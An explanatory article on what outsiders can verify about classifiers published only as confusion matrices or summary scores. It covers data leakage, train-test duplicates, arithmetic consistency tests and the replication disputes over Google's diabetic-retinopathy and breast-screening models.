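# Classifiers published as result matrices without their training data: what outsiders can and cannot check

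## What a result matrix shows and what it hides

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of several classes. For example, it might label a photograph of an eardrum "diseased" or "healthy", or a mutation "harmful" or "harmless". Developers build most modern classifiers by machine learning, which derives the program's behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A research team reporting a new classifier can release the examples, the code and the trained program, or it can release only tables of results, which leaves readers to judge a program they cannot run.

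### Building and testing a classifier

To build a program that spots ear disease, developers might collect photographs of eardrums and have doctors label each one diseased or healthy. Most of the photographs go into the training set, the labelled examples used to build the classifier. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that turn a photograph into an answer, until its answers match the doctors' labels as closely as possible. Nobody can run the trained model without the weights. Some classifiers take in a row of processed numbers, such as average redness and brightness, instead of the photograph itself. The table with one such row per item is the feature matrix.

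A classifier can do well on its training set simply by storing the answers, so the developers keep some labelled photographs out of training and measure performance on those. This is the test set. Say it has 100 photographs, 40 of diseased ears and 60 of healthy ones, with these results:

| | Classifier answers "diseased" | Classifier answers "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 diseased ears | 32 | 8 |
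| 60 healthy ears | 12 | 48 |

These four counts form a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right (80 of 100, or 80%). Sensitivity is the share of diseased ears that the classifier labels diseased (32 of 40, or 80%), and specificity is the share of healthy ears that it labels healthy (48 of 60, also 80%). Most classifiers produce a score, and the developers choose the cut-off above which the answer is "diseased". The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a random diseased ear scores higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The clinic's test set holds 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.85 means that the classifier puts 2,040 of them in the right order.

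A result matrix is any published table of a classifier's outputs, from the four counts in a binary confusion matrix to a file with one prediction for each of a million items.

All these scores can predict performance on new patients only if the test photographs are new to the classifier. Data leakage occurs when the classifier receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. The most obvious form is a copy of a training photograph in the test set, but a second photograph of the same patient can cause a similar problem. Geneticists call it circularity when a predictor is tested on mutations or genes it has already learned from. Tuning can also cause leakage. *Supervised Classification* (2017) gives the example of a method that labels each item by a vote of the *k* most similar training items. A developer who tries several values of *k* and keeps the one with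 the best test score has used the test set to build the classifier. The remedy is to lock the model, fixing every detail before testing it.

These problems are not rare. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a running list of papers affected by leakage, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 it had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

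### Levels of disclosure

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) sort AI papers into four types, depending on whether they come with only a description, with code, with data, or with both code and data. Classifiers need a finer scale because many fall between a bare description and open data.

| What the team publishes | What an outsider can compute | What stays hidden |
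|---|---|---|
| Summary scores | Whether the scores are arithmetically possible for a test set of the stated size | Usually the counts behind the scores, and always the items |
| Confusion matrix | Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, their margins of error, and the share of false alarms at other rates of disease | Which items the classifier got wrong; its results at other cut-offs |
| One prediction per item, with the true label | With scores, the AUC and results at any cut-off; results by hospital or age group, if the file lists them | The classifier's answer on any new item; which test items were also in training |
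| Feature matrix with labels | New classifiers built on the same numbers; duplicate rows; columns that give the answer away | Mistakes in turning raw data into features; the original classifier's behaviour |
| Runnable model | Performance on items that the outsider collects | What the model learned from; whether the published test was clean |
| Training set and code | Copies and shared patients, where the records identify them; the whole result, from scratch | Abandoned attempts that the team never recorded; performance on kinds of patient absent from the data |

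The levels are not cumulative. A team may release a runnable model without predictions, or a feature matrix without a model. Even a confusion matrix lets any reader use its four counts to estimate how often the classifier's "diseased" answers would be right at a different disease rate. Suppose 40% of the test set had diseased ears, but only 5% of the people who walk into the clinic do. At 80% sensitivity and specificity, only about 17% of the "diseased" answers in the clinic would be right.

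Teams often have decent reasons to stop near the top of the table. Medical records and images can identify patients, and *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, raises the same concern about the trained model. Researchers also often use data licensed from others, and Gundersen and colleagues note that this can limit their freedom to share even a processed version. A company that sells a classifier has little wish to give rivals what they need to copy it, and some developers fear that strangers would misuse a working model. Controlled access is a middle option, in which the holder releases data only to approved researchers and on conditions.

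### Two classifiers with the same matrix

Now suppose that, by mistake, 20 of the clinic's 100 test photographs are copies of training photographs, 8 of them diseased and 12 healthy. Classifier A gets all 20 right, along with 60 of the other 80. A different team tests Classifier B on 100 photographs with no copies among them.

| | Diseased ears, right answers | Healthy ears, right answers | All |
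|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the 20 copies | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 20 of 20 |
| A, on the other 80 | 24 of 32 | 36 of 48 | 60 of 80 |
| A, as published | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 80 of 100 |
| B, as published | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 80 of 100 |

Both teams publish the same four counts, so any calculation based only on the matrix gives the same answer for A as for B. The matrix therefore can't be used to tell the two classifiers apart, although one labels about 80% of unfamiliar photographs correctly and the other about 75%.

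Publishing one prediction per item does not, on its own, help an outsider detect overlap between the training and test data, because that requires comparing the two sets and the outsider has only the test set. A classifier trained without the copies could, in principle, give exactly the same 100 answers. Very confident scores might raise suspicion, but easy photographs produce them too.

With the list of training photographs in hand as well, the outsider strikes out the 20 copies, counts again and finds 60 right out of 80, or 75%. Both lists matter here. Someone with the training list but only the confusion matrix could not even count the copies, because four counts do not identify the test photographs. The sum behind this is short:

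overall accuracy = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *t*

where *d* is the share of copies in the test set, *c* the accuracy on the copies and *t* the accuracy on everything else. The matrix supplies only the left-hand side. If *d* is 0.2 and the overall accuracy 0.8, then *t* can be anything from 75% (every copy right) to 100% (every copy wrong).

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applies the same calculation to real data. About 8% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, were near-copies of training images, and most classifiers got 99% to 100% of those right. A classifier with 93% overall accuracy would score about 92.4% on the clean images, only 0.6 points lower. The inflation equals *d* × (*c* − *t*), so it is small when the classifier is nearly perfect and large when there are many copies and the task is hard.

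A score of 80 right out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 71% to 87%, so the five-point inflation is smaller than the margin of error. A larger test set would shrink that margin, but it would not reduce the inflation if the share of copies stayed the same.

### How often test sets contain training items

Researchers keep finding copies of training items in the test sets of datasets that their fields have used for years. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) found test items identical to training items in 17 of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection for classifying time series. In one of them, PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test items were copies. For 65 of the 128 datasets, nobody can check whether the same source supplied both training and test items, because the necessary information is missing. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 35% of the test set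 in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, had a copy or near-copy in the training set. The rate ranged from 2% for file folders to 82% for specifications, so some rows of a confusion matrix on this test set are far more exposed to the problem than others.

What counts as a copy is partly a matter of judgement. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then compared the pairs by eye. They counted 286 CIFAR-10 test images with a counterpart in training, where *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* counted about 800. In CIFAR-100, they found 891 among 10,000 test images. One common network got 2.9% of those 891 wrong, against 26.1% of the full test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the copies with fresh images, every network did worse, but on CIFAR-100 the ranking of the six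 networks did not change. A test set that contains copies can therefore still rank classifiers fairly, even though every published accuracy is too high.

The medical cases are worse. In February 2026 the curator of a widely used public set of brain scans released a new version and stated that it had no overlap between training and test images. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) tested that statement in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* Their first search linked 757 of the 1,600 test images to training images. A second search, which also recognised mirrored and rotated copies, raised the figure to 1,269. They then matched the scans to an older collection that did record patients, and found that only 87 test images had neither a copy nor a known patient in the training set. At most 87 of the 843 images that the first search had not linked were therefore clean.

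The ear clinic has a real counterpart. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, examined a public set of eardrum photographs from Chile in which 84 of the 160 test images had near-copies in training. Four networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on the whole test set. Each scored 0.99 on the copied images and between 0.88 and 0.93 on the rest. The exact size of that gap is doubtful because some of the published figures are inconsistent. When Xu and colleagues masked most of each photograph, one network scored 0.94 overall, 0.90 on the copied images and 0.60 on the others. Counting pairs, as in the clinic example, shows that the two partial scores allow an overall score of at most about 0.90, so all three cannot come from the same scores on the same images. This check uses only published figures. All four networks scored higher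 on the copied images, whether or not the photographs were masked, and that finding seems safe.

However, test items copied from the training data do not always raise a classifier's score. *From benchmark to user* audited a program that finds dental problems in photographs and found that 259 of its 1,500 test images had near-copies in the training data. The program scored lower on those images, 0.66 against 0.77 on the others, where 1 is perfect. They contained more marked findings each, about nine against six, which may have made them harder. Removing them barely changed the overall score. So an outsider who knew only that a test set overlapped with the training data could not be sure whether to adjust the score up or down.

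All of these audits depended on public images. Even with the images, it can be impossible to correct the results of earlier papers. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek, in *Letter to the Editor*, report duplicates in a popular set of breast ultrasound images and write that it is difficult to tell how much these affected the papers that used it. Most of those papers split the images at random, so the number of duplicates with copies in both the training and test sets differs from paper to paper.

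### Reproduction, replication and the truth of the claim

The U.S. National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproduction, which means getting the published result again from the same data and code, from replication, which means testing the same claim with new data and similar methods. Usage varies between fields, and some authors use one word for both.

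Reproducing a result does not show that a classifier will perform as well on new patients. An outsider who reruns Classifier A on the same 100 photographs, copies included, will again find that it gets 80 right. The rerun confirms that score, but the claim that A is right about 80% of new patients is still false. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats a rerun as a minimum check, "but insufficient alone".

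Reruns are still valuable, mostly because they let someone else examine what produced the result. Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers, spending at most 40 hours on each. They succeeded at least partly with 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data (86%), but with only 5 of the 15 that shared data alone (33%). The samples are small and time often ran out, so the difference is only suggestive.

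Research on predicting civil wars provides stronger evidence for sharing code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, examined 12 papers that had shared their complete code and data. They found leakage in four, which were the only four that claimed that complex machine learning clearly outperformed the much older method of logistic regression. Correcting the errors in one of them reduced the advantage in AUC from 0.14 to 0.01. They write that none of the errors "could have been caught by reading the papers". They also propose a form on which authors would argue that their model is free of leakage, but concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

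Replication avoids relying on the original test set, but its results are harder to interpret. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained on the Chilean photographs scored only 0.63 to 0.78 on photographs from Türkiye. Leakage in the Chilean data could explain part of that drop, and so could different cameras or patients. A high score on new photographs is not conclusive either. A model that used only the variation in colour saturation across the photograph scored 0.89 in Chile and 0.87 on photographs from Ohio. Lighting or camera settings probably differed between diseased and healthy ears in both places, but a reader who saw only those two scores would have concluded that the classifier generalised well.

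Outsiders can test the claim most directly by running the model, which does not require the training set. Photographs that a clinic takes after the developers have finished cannot be copies of training photographs, and if the patients are also new, the main sources of leakage are ruled out. But few teams in medical imaging let outsiders run their models. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* found that 13 of 113 deep-learning studies in leading radiology journals had shared their model, compared with 88 of 120 studies that used traditional regression. Regression models are probably shared more often because each is little more than a list of coefficients and fits in a printed table.

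## Papers that publish only accuracy scores

Many papers publish no confusion matrix, only two or three summary scores and the size of the test set. Each score is a fraction of whole numbers, and the scores in one paper usually come from the same counts, so only some combinations of scores are possible. A reader can therefore sometimes prove from the published figures alone that something is wrong.

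Suppose a paper tests a classifier on 20 positive items and 80 negative ones, and reports a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93. Sensitivity can only change in steps of 0.05, so 0.90 means the classifier got 18 positives right. A specificity of 0.95 means it got 76 negatives right, because 75 would round to 0.94 and 77 to 0.96. It therefore got 94 of the 100 items right, an accuracy of 0.94. The reported 0.93 is either a mistake or the result of a procedure that the paper doesn't describe.

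### The consistency test

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this sum into a general procedure:

1. Find out how many positive and negative items the test set holds. Anyone can count them if the test set is public.
2. Turn each score back into the range of values that round to it. A sensitivity of 0.90 becomes 0.895 to 0.905.
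3. Go through every possible number of correct positives. For each one, work out how many correct negatives each score would require.
4. Look for a whole number that satisfies all the scores at once. A single hit makes the scores possible. If there is no hit for any number of correct positives, the scores and the described test do not fit together.

In the example, 18 is the only number of correct positives that fits the sensitivity. With 18 correct positives, the accuracy requires 75 correct negatives but the specificity requires 76, so the search finds no counts that fit all three scores.

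Some authors cut off surplus digits instead of rounding. To allow for this, the procedure can double the width of every range. The 0.93 then passes, because its range extends to 0.94. This is too lenient here, since neither rounding 0.94 nor cutting off its digits gives 0.93, but it avoids false accusations.

Unlike a statistical test, the check involves no probability, so a failure proves that the scores or the assumed set-up are wrong, though it doesn't show which. Passing is much weaker evidence, especially for large test sets. For example, with 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives, about 1,700 different confusion matrices fit a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.94. Reporting the scores to more decimal places would rule out most of them.

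### Averages over several tests

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has served once as the test set. They can then pool all the answers into one confusion matrix, or compute the scores for each fold and average them. Pooled scores need no new method, because the test above works on the totals. Averaged scores do, as the same 100 items show when a team divides them unevenly into two folds:

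| | Positives right | Negatives right | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 5 of 5 | 43 of 45 | 1.00 | 0.956 | 0.96 |
| Fold 2 | 12 of 15 | 33 of 35 | 0.80 | 0.943 | 0.90 |
| Average of the two folds | | | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| All items pooled | 17 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The average row contains the same three scores that were impossible earlier. Averaging gives the five positives in the first fold as much weight as the fifteen in the second, so the average sensitivity is 0.90 although the classifier found only 17 of the 20 positives. With these two folds, an average sensitivity of 0.90 and an average specificity of 0.95 allow an accuracy of 0.93 or 0.95 but nothing between, so 0.94 is now impossible.

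The test has to search for a pair of counts in every fold, and the number of combinations grows rapidly. Five folds of ten positives and ten negatives already allow more than ten billion. Instead of checking every combination, Fazekas and Kovács use integer linear programming, a standard technique for deciding whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of linear conditions. It works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two, but not for scores with the unknown counts in the denominator.

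The test also requires the number of positives in each fold, which few papers give. If the authors stratified the folds, giving each nearly the same mix of positives and negatives, the reader can work it out. Otherwise the software tries every possible division (673 for 30 positives and 300 negatives in five folds) and counts the scores as inconsistent only if no division could produce them. When a paper doesn't say whether its scores were pooled or averaged, the reader can run both versions of the test and object only if the scores fail both.

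### Recovering what a paper left out

The same arithmetic can fill in missing numbers. Accuracy is a weighted average of the other two scores:

accuracy = *q* × sensitivity + (1 − *q*) × specificity

where *q* is the share of positives in the test set. It follows that accuracy can never be higher than both of the others, or lower than both, which a reader can check at a glance. Solving for *q* gives the mix of the test set from the scores alone:

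*q* = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012), in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, used formulas of this kind to recompute confusion matrices for 601 models from 42 studies. The models predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Different teams had scored them in different ways, and Bowes, Hall and Gray wanted to compare them. They later published the technique as *DConfusion* (2014).

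Rounding makes the formula imprecise. For scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.94 it gives *q* = 20%, but the unrounded values could put *q* anywhere from 0 to 40%. Bowes and his colleagues acknowledged that rounding and averaging over folds cause inaccuracies, and cited both to help explain a negative count in one of their recomputed matrices. Fazekas and Kovács object that DConfusion can therefore raise false alarms. Their procedure avoids this by carrying the ranges of possible unrounded values through every step.

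Papers often report only accuracy. In *RECLAIM*, Giobergia and Baralis (2022) work out the best and worst values that the unreported scores could have. An accuracy of 0.94 on the 20 positives and 80 negatives means six errors. Anywhere from none to all six could be missed positives, so sensitivity lies between 0.70 and 1.00. As long as there are fewer errors than items in either class, the width of this range is the number of errors divided by the number of positives. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for a rare disease but quite informative for a good classifier on a balanced test set. In their experiments, accuracy alone left sensitivity uncertain by 0.61 on a census dataset with few positives, but by only 0.009 on a balanced set of cat and dog photographs.

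They found that accuracy and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of "positive" answers that are right, allowed the narrowest reconstructions. Sensitivity alone gave the poorest ones because it carries no information about the negatives. Rounding widened the ranges here too. On the census data, the unrounded F1 score left a range of 0.09 for sensitivity, compared with 0.48 when they rounded the score to four figures.

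### Retinal vessels: one test set, two ways of scoring

Fazekas and Kovács had tried an early version of their test on programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. These programs classify each pixel as "vessel" or "not vessel". Researchers usually compare them on DRIVE, a public collection with 20 training and 20 test photographs. Everyone uses the same test images, so the published scores ought to be comparable.

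However, the retina fills only a disc in the middle of each photograph. *MS-DKC* (2026) puts the disc at about 69% of the pixels, with vessels covering about 12.5% of it. The rest is an empty border that any program labels correctly. Some teams score only the disc and others the whole rectangle, and most papers don't specify which. Counting the border changes the result a good deal:

accuracy on all pixels ≈ 0.69 × accuracy inside the disc + 0.31

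The same vessel markings that have an accuracy of 0.947 inside the disc have an accuracy of about 0.963 on the whole image. This difference can reverse a ranking. A program that scores 0.958 on all pixels scores about 0.939 inside the disc, so it is worse there than a rival that scores 0.950, but it looks better in a table that mixes the two kinds of score.

Scoring the border adds only negatives, so the consistency test can distinguish the two practices. In *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), Fazekas and Kovács applied the test to 100 papers. About 30% of the scores fitted neither practice, and each of the others fitted only one. Most of the papers ranked scores that were not comparable. Fazekas and Kovács could subtract the border from whole-image scores and draw up a corrected ranking. Scores that fitted neither practice cannot be corrected this way, because the test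 doesn't show how those scores were calculated.

Two years after this finding, *Overview of Deep Learning Methods for Retinal Vessel Segmentation* (2023) still described comparisons on DRIVE as "mostly consistent".

Results were more mixed for skin cancer. Fazekas and Kovács took ten highly cited papers on classifying photographs of skin lesions and could test seven. Two passed. Three had a few impossible sets of scores (one of 18, three of 27 and two of 32), which look like typing errors. In another, all 20 sets were impossible, and none of the alternative readings they tried, such as swapped columns, made them possible. The last reported scores weighted by class size in a way that turns "sensitivity" into plain accuracy. Both of these last two papers had more than 200 citations, and Fazekas and Kovács found later work that used their scores for comparison.

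### Preterm birth: a test set that grew

The most serious case involves attempts to predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the uterine muscle, recorded by electrodes on the pregnant woman's abdomen. Since 2008 researchers have had a public set of 300 recordings, 262 from pregnancies that went to term and 38 from preterm births. Several teams reported near-perfect predictions on it.

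With so few preterm cases, a classifier can score well in training by mostly predicting "term". A common remedy is oversampling, in which software creates artificial records that resemble the real records of the rarer class. The team must set the test records aside before oversampling. Otherwise, the classifier trains on artificial records modelled on the test records, and some artificial records also end up in the test set.

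Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how much oversampling before the split can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 random points and labelled a random tenth of them positive, so there was nothing to learn. The AUC was 0.95 when they oversampled before the split and 0.48, about the same as guessing, when they oversampled after it.

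Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies of the recordings and judged only three to be sound. Eleven seemed to have oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. They rebuilt all eleven, which meant programming more than fifty measurements of the signal, and chose the most favourable option where a paper left out a detail. Seven of the eleven had reported AUCs, from 0.89 to 0.99, and the rebuilt versions of those seven got 0.92 to 0.99 with oversampling before the split. When they used the same methods but oversampled after the split, the AUCs of all eleven fell to between 0.47 and 0.62. Even after they tuned the oversampling and picked the best of 19 algorithms, no study got above 0.65. The four studies that had not reported AUCs had reported accuracies of 83% to 97%, on data where always answering "term" is right 87% of the time.

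This evidence is strong but indirect, because nobody had the original teams' code. Fazekas and Kovács then reached the same conclusion about one of the eleven papers without rebuilding anything. (Kovács had also worked on the earlier study.) The paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation, and mentioned oversampling the preterm cases to 244. With 38 real cases, no pooled sensitivity can equal 0.9139, since 34 correct gives 0.895 and 35 gives 0.921. In case the scores were averaged across folds instead, Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of dividing the real records into five folds, and none could produce the reported scores.

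With 244 positives, they found a division that fit, but one fold has a single positive and 101 negatives and another has 100 positives and one negative. A random split would practically never produce this, so on its own it shows only that the scores are possible. The formula for *q* gives better support, because the three scores imply that 48% of the test items were positive. That matches the share with 244 positives, whereas the share in the real data is 13%.

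The check took far less work than rebuilding the study, but it could not establish how well the method performs, which is what a doctor would want to know. To measure that, Vandewiele and colleagues had to run the method properly, and they got an AUC of 0.57.

### The margin of error of a consistent result

When the scores do fit and the test set is small, the reader can often reconstruct the whole confusion matrix and use it to calculate a margin of error that the paper may have left out. In the first example, 18 of 20 positives were correct. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2021), in *Classifier uncertainty*, first treat every true sensitivity from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then weight each value by how probable it makes the observed result. For 18 of 20, the central 95% interval is about 0.70 to 0.97. (They report the shortest interval that contains 95%, which here is about 0.72 to 0.98.) This classifier,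 with a published sensitivity of 0.90, may therefore miss anywhere from about one positive in 30 to nearly one in three. The interval for specificity is narrower, about 0.88 to 0.98, based on 76 of 80 negatives correct.

Tötsch and Hoffmann collected 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 items. Only one was published with confidence intervals. The 95% interval was often more than 20 percentage points wide and sometimes more than 60, and for several classifiers they could not rule out performance worse than guessing. They found the classifiers' result matrices through an image search limited to small test sets, so the sample does not represent the whole literature.

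One of the 24 papers estimates the purity of cocaine, which Spanish prosecutors may treat as evidence of intent to sell. Its method correctly classified all 26 high-purity samples and 6 of 8 low-purity ones. The interval for sensitivity is 89% to almost 100%, but the interval for specificity is 43% to 95%, so a court could not rule out that the method wrongly labels more than half of low-purity samples as high. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many samples.

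### Consistent scores from a contaminated test

These intervals assume that the test items are new to the classifier, but neither the intervals nor the consistency test can confirm this. The ear clinic's Classifier A, for example, passes the consistency test despite its 20 copied photographs.

Even the preterm error could be detected only because it changed the size of the test set. Suppose a team had oversampled all 300 recordings, split them, and then deleted the artificial records from the test folds. Its classifier would still have trained on artificial records modelled on the test cases, so its scores would have been too high. But the scores would have come from 38 preterm and 262 term recordings, as the paper stated, and would have passed every consistency check.

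## Medical image classifiers rebuilt without the original data

A reader who doubts a classifier's published scores can rebuild it from its description and compare the results. This worked for the preterm-birth studies because the 300 recordings were public and the rebuilt classifiers learned from the same data as the originals. Hospitals and companies rarely release medical images, so outsiders usually have to train the rebuilt classifier on different ones. They usually lack the original code too, and a lower score can come from differences in either the images or the code. This problem arose with two well-known Google classifiers, one for diabetic eye disease and one for breast cancer.

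### Google's detector of diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph the retina and refer patients with moderate or worse damage to a specialist. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network to identify these patients. They collected 128,175 photographs from EyePACS, a US screening network, and three eye hospitals in India. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times. A photograph counted as positive if it showed moderate or worse retinopathy, signs of swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), or both.

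The team used 80% of the photographs to adjust the weights and 20% to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They trained ten networks this way and averaged their predictions. They tested the result on two sets of photographs. EyePACS-1 had 9,963 images from US clinics, and Messidor-2, a public collection, had 1,748 from three French hospitals. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each test image, and the majority decided the label. The AUC was 0.991 on the US images and 0.990 on the French ones.

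These scores pass the consistency test. EyePACS-1 had 683 positive and 8,105 negative images that were clear enough to grade. At the stricter of the team's two cut-offs, the reported sensitivity of 90.3% is possible only with 617 correct positives, and the specificity of 98.1% means between 150 and 158 false alarms. The same arithmetic reveals a typing error in the abstract, which gives 8,878 gradable images and says 7.8% were positive. With 683 positives, the share would be 7.7%. The paper's table gives 8,788 images, which fits the 7.8%. This arithmetic can't show whether the detector would do as well elsewhere.

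### The rebuilt detector

In *Reproduction study using public data*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), of the Arctic University of Norway, tried to rebuild Google's classifier without its code or training images. They used the same type of network, shrank the photographs to the same size, averaged ten networks as Google had, and adopted the training settings Google had since published. Their images came from a set of EyePACS photographs used in a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. By the National Academies' definitions this was a replication, because the training data were new.

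| | Original detector | Rebuilt detector |
|---|---|---|
| Images for training and tuning | 118,419 from the US and India | 57,146 from EyePACS, via Kaggle |
| Grades per training image | 3 to 7 | 1 |
| What counts as positive | Moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular oedema | Moderate or worse retinopathy |
| US test set | 9,963 images, 8 grades each | 8,790 other images, 1 grade each |
| Labels for Messidor-2 | Majority of 7 grades for each image | One grade per patient, from the worse eye |
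| AUC, US test set | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| AUC, Messidor-2 | 0.990 | 0.853 |

The margins of error on the rebuilt detector's scores are about 0.005 and 0.02, so chance doesn't explain the gap. On Messidor-2, at the cut-off meant for screening, the original detector missed 4% of the diseased images and raised a false alarm on 6% of the healthy ones, while the rebuilt detector missed 18% and raised a false alarm on 29%.

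### Why the gap has no single cause

Voets and colleagues gave four possible explanations: their images and grades were different, Google may have tuned its settings better, the original study may contain an error, or they may have misread the method. They wrote that they could not tell which was responsible.

There is good evidence that settings alone can matter this much. Google had not specified how it rescaled pixel values before training, so Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2018) tried three methods in an earlier draft of *Replication study*. Rescaling to between 0 and 1 gave AUCs of 0.86 on the Kaggle test images and 0.75 on Messidor-2. Rescaling to between −1 and 1 gave 0.94 and 0.80, and the third method fell in between. The images, labels and network design were the same each time. The choice of method moved the Kaggle AUC by 0.08, twice the gap that remained in the published version.

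Labels could also account for a lot, especially on Messidor-2. The grades that Voets and colleagues had for that set applied to patients, so if only the left eye was diseased, the healthy right eye also counted as positive. Suppose that a share *m* of the "positive" images were really healthy, and that a detector scored them like any other healthy image. It would rank each of them above a random negative only half the time, so a detector with a true AUC of 0.99 would appear to have

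AUC = (1 − *m*) × 0.99 + *m* × 0.5

This equals 0.853 when *m* is about 28%. So if about 28% of the positive labels belonged to healthy eyes, Google's own detector could have scored as badly on these labels as the rebuilt one did. Nobody has shown that the share was that high, but Google's team did suggest to Voets and colleagues that the per-patient grades might exaggerate the amount of disease.

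Google's team thought another cause was more important. A network trained on images from one source may adapt to that source's cameras and patients, and the team had found in earlier experiments that this could change the AUC by 10%. This could explain the larger drop on the French photographs, but so could the labelling problem.

The size of the training set probably doesn't explain why the rebuilt detector did worse, because Google's detector stopped improving at about 40,000 images. Voets and colleagues also removed the photographs that were too poor to grade, about a fifth of the Kaggle set, but their detector did no better. They suspected that images 299 pixels wide were too small to show the damage clearly, but Google had used the same size.

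The original study may also contain an error, although Voets and colleagues did not think their result invalidated its main finding. Other teams had built successful detectors of diabetic retinopathy, and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved one in 2018. These successes support the general claim that neural networks can detect the disease, but they are much weaker evidence that this particular network scored 0.99.

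A small file with the original detector's score for each of the 1,748 Messidor-2 photographs could have helped explain why Voets and colleagues got a lower AUC. The photographs and per-patient labels were already public, so anyone with the scores could have recalculated the original detector's AUC on the labels that Voets and colleagues used. A result near 0.85 would have suggested that the labels caused the gap, and a result near 0.99 that the training did. Publishing the file would not have exposed any new patient photographs.

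### Google's breast-screening model

The second dispute was over a classifier for mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. It appeared in *Nature* in 2020, in a paper by McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. The system combined three networks, which looked at single lesions, single breasts and the whole case, and averaged their scores. The team trained it on British and American mammograms and tested it on women it had kept out of training:

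- In the UK test set of 25,856 women, 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The AUC was 0.889.
- In the US test set of 3,097 women, 686 had a cancer diagnosis within 27 months. The AUC was 0.811.

The team then compared the system's decisions with the radiologists' original ones. In the US, its specificity was 5.7 percentage points higher than the radiologists' and its sensitivity 9.4 points higher. In the UK, where two people read every mammogram, its specificity was 1.2 points higher than the first reader's, and its 2.7-point lead on sensitivity was within the margin of error. It did not beat the British readers' joint decision, but it came within the 5-point margin the team had set in advance.

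The US scores are hard to check by arithmetic. Google had mammograms from every woman who had been biopsied, but from only about 5% of the others. To restore the original balance, the team counted each woman without a biopsy 23.61 times and each woman with a benign biopsy 0.64 times. A false alarm for a woman without a biopsy therefore lowers the specificity 37 times as much as one for a woman with a benign biopsy, and the specificity is not a simple fraction of whole numbers.

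The scores also depend heavily on what counts as cancer. In a separate comparison with six radiologists, the system's AUC was 0.740 when the team counted cancers found within 27 months, and 0.871 when they counted only those found within 12 months and left out the women diagnosed later. The radiologists' average rose by a similar amount, from 0.625 to 0.750. An outsider who rebuilt the system and used a different follow-up period could easily get a very different AUC, even if the classifier were identical.

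### The objection and Google's reply

Google did not release the code. McKinney and colleagues wrote that it depended too heavily on the company's internal tools and hardware, but that their description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in October 2020, the Toronto computational biologist Benjamin Haibe-Kains and more than 20 co-authors argued that the missing material turned McKinney and colleagues' paper into "a promotion of a closed technology".

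They backed this up with a list of the settings needed to rebuild the three networks, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Of the 16 settings that applied, the paper gave seven, left out eight and was unclear about one. It also omitted the settings for augmentation, the random changes developers make to training images to increase their variety.

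Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested that Google could publish its code even if nobody else could run it unmodified, show on a small public dataset how the system processes images, or release the trained model. They also suggested that, if Google could not share the images, it could publish the model's predictions with the true labels. For the UK test set, that would have been a table of 25,856 rows, from which outsiders could have recalculated the AUC and tried other cut-offs.

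*Nature* printed a reply from seven Google authors alongside the objection. They pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to the British images, the larger of the two sources, and that another group had already published results using them. The American images belonged to a hospital system that had shared them only with Google, so Google could not pass them on. They said much of the code was already public and the rest, which dealt mainly with moving data around Google's computers, was "of scant scientific value". They supplied the missing settings and more detail on augmentation in an addendum to the original paper.

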